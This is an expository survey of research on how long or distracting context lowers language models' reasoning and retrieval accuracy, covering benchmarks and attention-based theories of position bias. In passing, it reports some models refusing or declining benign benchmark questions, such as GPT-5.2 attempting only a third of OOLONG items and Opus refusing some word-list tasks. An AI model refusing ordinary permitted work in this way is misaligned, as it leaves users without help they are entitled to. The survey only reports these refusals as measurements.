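Most of the models in these experiments wrote little or no reasoning before answering. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five newer reasoning models and counted the tokens they used on each problem. The models received each problem both alone and after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data. The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, which contains 400 olympiad-level maths problems with short answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. The table compares the two conditions.

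| Model and test | Correct, alone | Correct, after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, maths | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B, maths | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, maths | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, maths | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% |
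| Kimi K2 Thinking, maths | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, science | 85.1 | 82.1 | 12,364 | 6,939 | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 84.1 | 82.6 | 3,638 | 2,047 | −44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 78.3 | 57.6 | 10,762 | 3,711 | −66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, science | 89.6 | 89.6 | 12,927 | 10,922 | −16% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, science | 81.6 | 78.0 | 11,121 | 7,619 | −31% |

All five models reasoned less on both tests, and accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in reasoning of up to 74%, comes from a different condition, in which the model had already answered one unrelated problem in the same conversation. In that condition, Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning on the science questions fell from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point.

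In the traces that Rodionov and colleagues read, the models showed no sign of confusing the Shakespeare plays with the problem. At most, a model remarked that the plays were irrelevant and continued with the problem. The models mostly shortened the end of their reasoning. On a set of easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner when the plays preceded the problem, but wrote 36% less after that point, where it would normally check its work.

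To confirm that the context caused this, the researchers took nearly finished traces, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue the same shortened traces with different amounts of Shakespeare before them. Without any Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so in 46% of cases, and the word "wait", which often introduces a second check, appeared about half as often.

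### Does thinking less explain the loss?

Shorter reasoning probably explains part of the accuracy loss in reasoning models. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) studied prompts that contain several tasks, where models also spend fewer reasoning tokens on each task. It measured how many tokens each task received, then imposed the same limit when the model solved that task alone. Accuracy fell in a similar pattern, most on tasks that normally take long reasoning. So a smaller reasoning budget can lower accuracy even without extra context. However, a forced limit may do more damage than a voluntary stop, because a model that stops by itself has usually reached an answer.

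Rodionov and colleagues tested the reverse by making the models think more. They took reasoning traces that the models had written with Shakespeare's plays in the context, added a sentence telling the model to check everything again, and let it continue. Gemma's maths score rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the context and to 71.8% with them removed, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well below the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone. One percentage point is only four problems on this test, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. But Gemma's results suggest that irrelevant text makes checking less effective as well as less frequent.

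The researchers also trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, on examples with irrelevant text added. Before this training, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare to maths problems cut the model's reasoning from 2,671 tokens to 1,908 and its accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%. After it, the reasoning hardly shortened, from 2,869 tokens to 2,806, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%. Restoring the length of the reasoning so reduced the loss only from 3.1 points to 2.3. When the irrelevant text was earlier conversation, the loss after training shrank from 2.3 points to 1.6 with 16,000 tokens, but grew from 5.4 points to 6.3 with 32,000.

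Within a single model, too, the number of reasoning tokens does not seem to fully explain differences in accuracy. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote similar amounts of reasoning after Shakespeare (3,711 tokens) and after an unrelated earlier problem (4,476 tokens), but it answered 57.6% correctly in the first case and 72.5% in the second.

Shorter reasoning also can't explain some of the older results. In the MMLU test, Du and colleagues asked for only the number of the correct option, so there was no reasoning trace to shorten, but Llama still lost about 20 points when they padded the input with blank space. There must therefore be at least two effects across these experiments. Reasoning models stop checking too soon when the context is long, and some models use the information less well even when they do the same amount of work.

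### Reciting the evidence before solving

If long context lowers accuracy, a model should do better when it works from a short extract. Du and colleagues tested this by first having the model read the whole input and copy out the relevant parts word for word. The model then receives only the copied text and the question, as if in a new chat. The table shows Mistral's percentage of correct answers on GSM8K with essays as filler.

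| Tokens of filler | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 26,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from the whole input | 70.6 | 49.3 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 35.5 |
| Reciting, then solving | 76.2 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 69.1 | 66.7 |

The method added 31.2 points at the longest setting and 5.6 points with no filler, so the shorter context explains only part of the benefit. Repeating the evidence may explain the rest.

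The gains were much smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, where it had to pick out the right documents from a collection. On the harder of two question sets, its accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points. The gain was nearly the same at 4,000 tokens (2.0 points) and 128,000 tokens (2.2 points), although a method that counters the effect of length should help more as the input grows. On the easier set, the gain at 128,000 tokens was zero. Copying out the right documents both shortens the input and removes misleading documents, so this test can't show which of the two changes helped.

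The method works only if the model copies the right text accurately and completely, because the second step has no access to the original. If a model recites the main rule of a lease clause but leaves out the exception for the first year, the second prompt misstates the lease, and careful reasoning can't recover the exception. Du and colleagues did not report RULER results for the small open models because copying failures made these models score lower than they did with the ordinary method. The models that lost most from long inputs were therefore also the least able to use the method on a realistic task.

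The order of the steps matters too. *RecaLLM* (2026) found that models retrieved information from their context much less accurately after solving a maths problem than before it. Models often made up the value even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the exact words that preceded the value. Reciting the relevant facts before reasoning avoids this, but in some tasks the needed fact becomes clear only partway through. *RecaLLM* instead lets the model alternate between reasoning and quoting, and restricts each quotation to text that occurs in the context. This guarantees accurate quotations, but the model still has to choose the right passage and quote enough of it.

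## Which is harder for a model: many facts, linked facts or distracting text?

Combining many facts and following linked facts are both much harder for current models than finding a single fact, which leading models now do almost perfectly in inputs of half a million tokens. It isn't clear which of the two is harder, partly because most tests of linked facts also contain many facts. Distracting text does little harm when it is obviously irrelevant, but it can do as much harm as relevant text when the model has to work through it to determine that it is irrelevant.

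### Finding one fact

The first popular long-context test, from 2023, hid one "needle" sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. RULER (2024) added more needles and some simple tracing tasks, and NoLiMa (2025) used questions that shared few words with the needle. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* reports results as of September 2025 for inputs of about 128,000 tokens. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 88% of questions correctly when one document held the answer and 70% when it had to link several documents. No model scored above 25.6% on another task, MRCR, in which the model must return one of several near-identical items from a long chat, such as the sixth riddle about cars.

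Scores have risen since then. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, and the leading ones scored close to the maximum on finding facts, even at 512,000 tokens. The next table gives its percentage scores for two open models at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. In GraphWalks, the model reads a list of the connections in a network and has to trace them.

| Model | Finding facts | GraphWalks | MRCR |
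|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 → 99.1 | 75.1 → 42.7 | 91.1 → 62.8 |
| Kimi Linear | 99.2 → 98.4 | 68.5 → 55.1 | 94.3 → 81.5 |

The MRCR scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because this version had only four similar items. Within each row, though, the models find a fact almost as well when the input is longer, but do considerably worse on the other two tasks. One exception is Qwen3.5-35B, which scored 78.3% on GraphWalks at both lengths.

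### A puzzle with three dials

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) uses logic puzzles to vary several demands separately. Each puzzle describes a few people, lists statements that change their attributes in sequence, and ends with a question about one person.

The sample puzzle has three people. Brent starts out in green socks and purple gloves and last listened to classical music. Anthony starts out in purple socks and yellow gloves and last listened to disco. Under the first statement, everyone in green socks listens to electronic music. Under the second, anyone who is wearing purple gloves and last listened to classical music changes into yellow gloves. After 20 such statements, the model has to say what colour Brent's socks are.

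Brent meets the second statement's condition at the start, but the first statement changes that, so Brent's gloves stay purple. A model that skips the first statement will wrongly conclude that Brent's gloves turn yellow, and may then misapply every later statement about people in yellow gloves.

The first setting is the number of statements, from 20 to 250. The second, intrinsic difficulty, runs from 1 to 10 and controls the number of people and attributes, and how many conditions and changes a statement can contain. The third is the percentage of statements that change something about the person in the question, from 5% to 95%. The rest are distractors. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 reasoning models, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers for the two best.

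| Dial | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, 20 → 250 | 100 → 76 | 99 → 68 |
| Intrinsic difficulty, 1 → 10 | 100 → 82 | 96 → 80 |
| Relevant statements, low → middle → high share | 97 → 89 → 91 | 93 → 89 → 88 |

Increasing the number of statements lowered scores the most. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 and o3 scored above 50%, and most of the other models scored between 20% and 30%. Kaiser and colleagues use the number of statements to represent germane load, the effort that goes into learning, but it fits intrinsic load better because each extra statement is another update to apply in order. The results also reveal little about the effect of length in tokens, since the puzzle and the model's answer together had to fit into 32,000 tokens.

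The ranking of the dials depends partly on how far each one turns. The number of statements rises 12.5-fold, while the average number of conditions in a statement rises only 5.5-fold. The regression that Kaiser and colleagues fitted to their results allows a fairer comparison. It has the form

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β_d·d + β_N·log₁₀N + β_ρ·ρ + β_ρ²·ρ²

where d is intrinsic difficulty, N is the number of statements and ρ is the relevant share. Doubling N doubles the number of clauses in the puzzle, and so does raising d from 3 to 7. For GPT-5, the first change divides the odds of a correct answer by 4.7 and the second by 4.8. For o3 the figures are 3.6 and 2.4, and for Qwen3-32B they are 2.3 and 3.2. For the same number of clauses, then, neither dial is consistently more costly than the other.

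### Distractors that need checking

Most models were least accurate when between a quarter and half of the statements were relevant, and more accurate when the share was lower or higher. This was unexpected because, if irrelevant statements only made the task harder, accuracy should have risen steadily as they became rarer.

The design of the puzzles suggests an explanation, though Kaiser and colleagues did not test it. The second statement in the sample is a distractor because it changes someone other than Brent, but a model can only tell this if it knows what Brent last listened to. So the model has to check distractors against Brent's current state, just as it does relevant statements. But it can use shortcuts at the extremes. When few statements affect Brent, the starting value is often still correct, at least in short puzzles. When nearly all do, the last statement that changes anyone's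 socks probably changes Brent's. Neither shortcut works well in the middle of the range.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

In most models, the most common error was a properly worded answer with the wrong final value, which suggests that the model failed to track the updates correctly. Qwen3-32B made this error in 2,541 of its 3,500 puzzles with 250 statements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead reached the token limit before it could answer in 268 of 350 puzzles of that length.

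A follow-up paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026), separates failing to finish a puzzle from finishing with a wrong answer. Accuracy is the share of puzzles a model finishes, multiplied by the share of finished puzzles it gets right. Many of the weaker models finished but were often wrong, whereas the Gemini 2.5 models were usually right when they finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini had almost the same accuracy, 75% and 76%, but Gemini wrote an average of 14,416 tokens per puzzle and o4-mini wrote 6,232.

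The follow-up also measured how many tokens each model writes per clause it must process to track the person in the question. The averages ranged from 13.7 to 127. A puzzle of difficulty 5 with 250 statements, half of them relevant, has about 1,125 such clauses. At a constant rate, the most concise model would need about 15,000 tokens and the wordiest about 143,000, more than four times the output limit. Some of the drop in accuracy on long puzzles therefore comes from this limit, and a wordy model might do much better with a higher one.

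### Is "context saturation" more than a new name?

Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, proposes a general account of overload in which "context saturation" occurs when the relevant and irrelevant tokens together exceed a model's working-memory capacity, W. Performance should then drop sharply, wherever the relevant facts appear in the input.

Adapala tested this with 200 questions that required linking two or three facts. The prompts contained the necessary facts alone, with irrelevant passages from other documents, or with neutral filler of the same length. Three of the five models, including Llama-3-70B, got no question right in any condition, so their results can't show an effect of load. For a model as large as Llama-3-70B, a score of zero may well point to a fault in the prompts or the scoring. GPT-4o's scores fell from 65% to 55%, but the trend was not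 statistically significant, and many of its outputs broke off before the final answer.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had an accuracy of 85% with the facts alone. This fell to 82%, 78% and 72% as the share of irrelevant text rose to 20%, 50% and 80%. With neutral filler, it scored 82%. The gap between 72% and 82% suggests that irrelevant passages did more harm than length did, although the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

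But this is the familiar effect of distractors. The results don't support the new part of the theory, because the decline was gradual, with no sudden drop at a threshold. Adapala did not measure W independently, so the theory can't predict where the drop should occur. The paper also gets basic details wrong, such as dating Llama 3, a model from 2024, to March 2025. Its results are best treated as weak evidence about one old model.

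### When nearly every line matters

In the tests described so far, much of the text is irrelevant to the answer. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) instead asks questions that depend on the whole input. The synthetic half of the benchmark gives a model a long list of short texts, each with a date and a user's name. The model has to classify each text, for example as spam or not, and then answer a question about the labels, such as which is the most common or whether a label's frequency changed after a certain date. Each text is easy to classify, so the difficulty is in combining the results.

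Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. To find out why, Bertsch and colleagues printed the correct label beside each text. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists. Misclassification therefore explains little of the failure. Even with the labels supplied, the models had trouble selecting and counting the right items.

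The scoring probably exaggerates the effect of length on questions with numeric answers. An answer that is off by n scores 0.75ⁿ of a point. A model that counts 99 items instead of 100 gets 0.75. One that counts 990 instead of 1,000 makes the same relative error but gets less than 0.06. Questions whose answer is a label, a date or a user's name don't have this problem.

Many models sometimes gave no answer. With 256,000 tokens of input, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on reasoning in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 45%. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 11.8% of cases, a drop that Bertsch and colleagues could not explain. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of its sampled traces. It tended to label every text before working out which ones the question concerned, and it scored below random guessing.

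OpenAI's models were more likely to refuse. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 32%. When it did answer, GPT-5.2 was right more often (52.8% against 44.5%), though it may have skipped the harder questions. Across all the questions, GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%.

More reasoning helped only with short lists. GPT-5-nano did better at high effort than at low effort up to about 64,000 tokens, after which the two settings performed about equally. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that high effort makes the model more likely to write out a label for every text, which works well as long as there is room for the labels.

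The other half of the benchmark uses transcripts of live Dungeons & Dragons games, for which fans have recorded every dice roll and spell. An episode averages 55,000 tokens. This task is harder to break into separate items because players discuss the same event several times or revise it later. GPT-5 scored about 16 points lower when it used a search tool to look up passages in up to five steps than when it read the whole episode. Although search works well for finding a single fact, it can miss some when the model needs to find them all.

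### More to check in the same number of tokens

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gave models lists of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asked them to find five neighbouring words with a certain property. In the simplest task, each of the five words had to match its own pattern, such as a given prefix. In another task, the five words had to be in alphabetical order, so the model had to compare each word with the next. A second version of the test used word lists from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens.

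Some lists also contained eight near misses, which were sequences in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair in the middle. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at high reasoning effort, with at most 16,000 tokens of output.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words matching patterns | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Alphabetical run, random words | 97 | 62 | 43 |
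| The same, with scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with near misses clustered near the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Longest alphabetical run, random words | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Alphabetical run, real documents | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| The same, with scattered near misses | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| The same, with near misses clustered near the target | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Alphabetical order, which requires comparing neighbouring words, was harder for GPT-5.4 and Gemini than matching each word to a pattern. Opus was an exception only because it refused to answer 13% of the pattern questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 still scored 96% on patterns but 2% on alphabetical order. Three open models, MiniMax 2.7, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 397B, scored between 45% and 76% on patterns and no more than 8% on alphabetical order.

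Jain and Velingker emphasise the collapse caused by scattered near misses, but that result is hard to interpret. By chance, a random list of 26,000 words already contains roughly 400 groups of five that are in order apart from one swapped middle pair, so planting eight more barely adds to the search. A model limited to 16,000 output tokens also can't write out a check of every word. The models presumably found the original target because it stood out somehow, and the planted near misses may have stood out in the same way. Even so, a model that had narrowed the list to the target and the eight planted near misses should have been able to compare them. In real documents, eight near misses lowered Opus's score by 12 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged.

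The models scored higher when the near misses were clustered around the target than when the list had no near misses. The cluster probably shows the model where to look, as Jain and Velingker suggest. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models can resist distractors, but it shows that the arrangement of a text can matter more than the amount of misleading material in it.

Their clearest result came when they increased the density of the input by using shorter words, so that 60,000 words fit in the same 128,000 tokens. With an output limit of 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. The input was no longer than before, so the drop must come from the larger number of words to compare, or possibly from something about the short words themselves.

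Raising the output limit can also improve scores, but it doesn't always. An increase from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens lifted GPT-5.4 from 62% to 92% on the original lists. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 64,000 tokens for five questions on which it had run out of tokens, it ran out again on some and refused to answer the others after writing 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

### Following updates in the models of 2026

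LEAPS covers the newest models of any benchmark in this area, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It does not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better. Half of its 12 tasks test state tracking, which means keeping a value correct through a sequence of updates. In one, the model tracks balls hidden under cups as someone swaps the cups around. In others, it tracks the orders in a market or the code in a software project. The other six test pattern learning, where the model has to predict something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from past games.

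Yen and colleagues report the leading models' results as standard scores, which give how many standard deviations each result is above or below the average across all models and lengths. The last row shows the results for simple guesses, such as assuming that nothing has changed.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
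| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Simple guess | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

At 8,000 tokens, the four models scored almost the same on state tracking. At 128,000, their scores were far apart, though all were still well above the simple guess. At 512,000, the leading models were often no better than the guess on three of the tasks: the cup game, a similar game with piles of coins, and the market orders. These results come from 50 questions per task at medium reasoning effort.

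Pattern learning declined less, but more examples should make a pattern easier to learn, so even a flat score means the model is not benefiting from the extra text. Some models infer a rule from too few examples. In two examples, the answer was the last number in a row of market data, and GPT-OSS-120B inferred that this was the rule and did not use the rest of the input.

The coin game gives the most direct comparison between many facts and linked facts. Most of its updates add a coin to a pile or remove one, and their order hardly matters, because a model can add up the changes at the end. Order matters more when two piles are swapped, because every later update to those piles depends on the swap. When Yen and colleagues raised the share of swaps from 10% to 90%, with about the same number of updates, scores on short inputs fell by as much as half, so linked updates were harder. By 128,000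 tokens, both versions scored about 60%, which is below the simple guess.

Models struggle partly because of the method they choose. The cup game has 100 tables, but the question concerns only one, so about 99% of the swaps are irrelevant. If a swap takes about 12 tokens to describe, an input of 128,000 tokens contains roughly 10,000 swaps, of which about 100 matter. A model could copy out those 100 and follow them in a few thousand tokens. In one trace that Yen and colleagues quote, a Qwen model instead worked through the whole list swap by swap until it ran out of tokens. The researchers told the models not to solve these tasks with code. An agent that can run a program could track the cups exactly, but this wouldn't help with updates that are hard to express as code.

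### Why further training can lower the score

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions or to reason. In LEAPS, the base models often matched or beat the versions with further training. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-35B scored −0.20 on state tracking as a base model and −0.93 as a reasoning model, while Nemotron-3-30B scored −0.48 and −1.06. The difference was smaller in models that had learned to follow instructions but wrote no long reasoning. Gemma 4 31B scored −0.20 before this training and −0.46 after it, and the two versions of Kimi Linear were about equal.

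The result doesn't necessarily mean that further training damages a model's ability to track updates. At 8,000 tokens, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored higher, 0.97 against 0.46. As the input grew, reasoning models increasingly used up their allowance of about 16,000 tokens before answering, and a missing answer earns no credit. A base model answers at once, and on several tasks even a rough guess earns partial credit.

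Raising the token limit did not solve the problem, since scores stopped improving between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The limit could still be a cause, because a model that works through 10,000 swaps one at a time would need far more than 32,000 tokens. On GraphWalks, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-35B scored 78.3% at 128,000 tokens, while the base model scored 27.9%. Further training therefore seems to help when a model can finish its reasoning within the limit, and to hurt when the model learns to start a procedure that is too long to finish.

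## Why would more text weaken the use of a fact that is still in view?

Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens in the input, so added text can shrink the share that goes to a fact. This dilution can't be the whole explanation, because small models also lost accuracy when researchers hid the added text from attention. The structure of the network also favours the start and end of an input, and models are trained much less on long distances between tokens than on short ones. The evidence is strongest for the effect of position, since changing attention inside older models recovered some of the accuracy they lost on facts in the middle.

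### The attention formula

For every token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. With i for the current position and j for any position up to i, the head's scores s, weights a and output z are

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √w

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ), where r runs over all positions from 1 to i

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query qᵢ and the key kⱼ match well. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Each list has w entries, and dividing by √w stops long lists from producing extreme scores. The function exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s. Dividing by the sum turns the scores into weights aᵢⱼ that add up to one, and the head's output zᵢ is the average of the values vⱼ, weighted by aᵢⱼ.

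The sum stops at position i because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, point out that the formula never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero. A head can make each irrelevant token's weight tiny, but these weights can add up over a million tokens.

### Dilution in numbers

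Suppose that one token holds the fact and scores d higher than each of the other n − 1 tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is then

e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

The table shows this weight for two values of d. In the last row, 100 of the other tokens are distractors that score only 2 below the fact.

| | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| d = 15 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
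| d = 10, with 100 distractor tokens | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With d = 10, the fact gets nearly all the attention in a short text and almost none in a very long one. A modest rise in d prevents most of this loss, and a rise of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, keeps the fact's weight the same when the text becomes a thousand times longer. Each distractor in the table takes as much attention as about 3,000 neutral tokens, so a hundred distractors in a text of 1,000 tokens reduce the fact's weight more than 99,000 extra neutral tokens would.

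The table also suggests how length and position could interact. A fact with d = 15 at the start of the input and one with d = 10 in the middle get nearly the same weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, but very different weights in one of 100,000. A small disadvantage in score might therefore do no harm until the text is long. Consistent with this, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, gave Mistral-7B lists of paired identifiers and measured its attention to the pair it was asked about. Attention fell off more steeply away from the favoured positions as the list grew.

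Real models can counter dilution in several ways. Training can produce sharper scores. A model also has many heads, and a few of them picking out the fact may be enough. An early layer can also copy the fact into a later token's representation, where later layers can read it. Yu and colleagues saw some specialisation between layers in Mistral-7B. Around layers 15 to 20 of 32, attention went to the requested pair, while in shallower layers most of it went to the start or end of the prompt, wherever the pair was.

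These ways around dilution evidently work for simple searches, since the leading models in tests by Yen and colleagues found single facts almost perfectly in 512,000 tokens. Dilution also doesn't explain some of the losses. When Du and colleagues masked the filler, they removed it from the sum in the formula. The fact's weight should therefore have stayed the same, but accuracy still fell. In tests by Levy and colleagues, accuracy fell even when the padding was more copies of the relevant paragraphs, which should have raised the relevant text's share of attention.

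### Why both ends have an advantage

A fact's influence on the answer depends on more than one layer of attention, because each layer works on the output of the layer before. For example, a text might have three tokens, each giving equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token's representation is an equal mix of all three tokens. The second layer averages the three positions again, but by then the first token makes up all of the first position, half of the second and a third of the third. The first token's total share of the third token's representation is therefore 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/9, or 61%.

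Real networks also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to what the position already held instead of replacing it. The last row of the table assumes that half of each position's content carries over unchanged.

| Share of the third position's content that comes from each token | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
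| Two layers with residual connections | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The causal mask gives the first token more influence because every later token can attend to it, both directly and through the tokens in between. Residual connections give the last token more influence because they pass its own content straight through. As a result, the middle token in this example has the least influence, regardless of what the tokens mean.

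Wu and colleagues proved the general form of the first effect, showing that in a network with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text contains.

Position encodings, which give the network each token's position, usually have the opposite effect. One method, ALiBi, subtracts m(i − j) from the score, a penalty of m for each token of distance. With m = 0.001, a fact 10,000 tokens back would lose 10 points, its entire advantage in the first row of the dilution table. The more common rotary method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position, so the score depends on the distance between them. Wu and colleagues show that this can also favour recent tokens, though much less strongly.

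The mask and a distance penalty do not produce a U by themselves in this theory. Wu and colleagues found that, after t layers, the influence of a token x steps back is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) · e^(−mx)

where the first factor, a binomial coefficient, grows with the number of routes through the layers and the second is the penalty. The expression peaks at x = t / (e^m − 1). For 32 layers and m = 0.1, that is about 300 tokens back, so the curve is a hump. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

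Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, obtained the U by adding residual connections, which Wu and colleagues had left out of their proof. In their theory, each layer has a number λ between 0 and 1, which is the share of the layer's output that comes from attention. The rest is carried over from the layer before. Lower values of λ favour recent tokens. The researchers measured λ in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used it to predict how much each input token would influence the next word. They compared these predictions with the measured influence, defined as how much a small change to each token would alter the model's output.

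The average mismatch between the predicted and measured curves was 0.09 of the text's length across 30 combinations of model and text collection, compared with 0.62 for the version without residual connections. Fixing λ at one half, as in the three-token example, gave a mismatch of 0.60, because most of the influence still shifts to the first token over dozens of layers. The theory also correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 tests in which the researchers strengthened or weakened attention.

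Most of these texts were only 256 tokens long, with some checks at 2,048. The predictions also relied on values of λ from trained models, so they can't fully separate the effects of structure from those of training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, avoided this problem by measuring an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random parameters. The U was already there, and its shape was almost the same with and without rotary encodings, so position encodings aren't necessary for it, at least at the start of training.

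### A U in influence is not a U in accuracy

Chowdhury also measured the trained network and found that the gap in influence between the ends and the middle had grown from about a hundredfold to about a thousandfold. He concludes that the structure makes exact retrieval from the middle very hard under standard training. This conclusion is too strong, because a token's average influence on the next word doesn't measure how well the model can find that token when a question requires it. In ordinary text the next word depends mostly on recent words, so low influence from the middle may do no harm.

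Herasimchyk and colleagues found a clear U shape in the influence profile of Qwen3-8B's base version, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy depended little on position in the English 20-passage test by Li and colleagues. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found no position effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple questions, which is further evidence that a model can overcome the structural preference. Herasimchyk and colleagues are more cautious than Chowdhury and leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

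Another set of measurements seems to contradict the theory that more layers strengthen the advantage of text at the start. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* measured each position's importance at every layer in GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, mostly in windows of ten words. The importance of recent positions rose steadily with depth, while that of early positions peaked in the first layers and then declined.

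The theory and these measurements may be compatible. The theory traces which input token the information came from, whereas the measurements show which position holds it at a given layer. By the final layer, all the useful information must be at the last position, because the model predicts the next token from there. Recent positions would therefore become more important in later layers even if most of the information had come from the first word.

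### What training contributes

Training can strengthen, weaken or reshape the structural preference. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch to recall words from lists of 64 random nouns. Models trained to recall the whole list in any order usually began their answers with the start of the list, while those trained to recall only the last one to seven words did best with the words nearest the end. When GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy was U-shaped, higher for words near either end of the list than for those in the middle. The more recent Llama-3.2 1B design still recalled almost everything, though it tended to begin its answers from either end of the list.

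The causal mask seems to matter for the first result, because T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, learned the same whole-list task without favouring the start. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted layers where much of the attention went to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. Recall of whole lists got worse, especially for the first word, but recall of the last few words hardly changed. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped curve disappeared because accuracy fell. This shows that the sinks support recall from early positions, but it doesn't offer a way to improve recall from the middle.

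Wu and colleagues also found that the U depended on the training data. Their small networks developed it when the correct answer was always at the start or end of the training examples, but not when the answer was equally likely to be anywhere. This result and Chowdhury's are compatible if the structure sets an initial preference and the training data determine how much of that preference remains. Useful information is probably not spread evenly over all distances in real training text, but none of these experiments measured that.

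Long distances between tokens are also rare in training because a text of N tokens contains only N − x pairs that are x tokens apart. A training window of 8,192 tokens has 8,191 neighbouring pairs but only 192 pairs at a distance of 8,000, and a document of 8,000 tokens or fewer has none. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, cite An and colleagues, who attribute the gap between the input length a model accepts and the length it can use well to this shortage of distant pairs.

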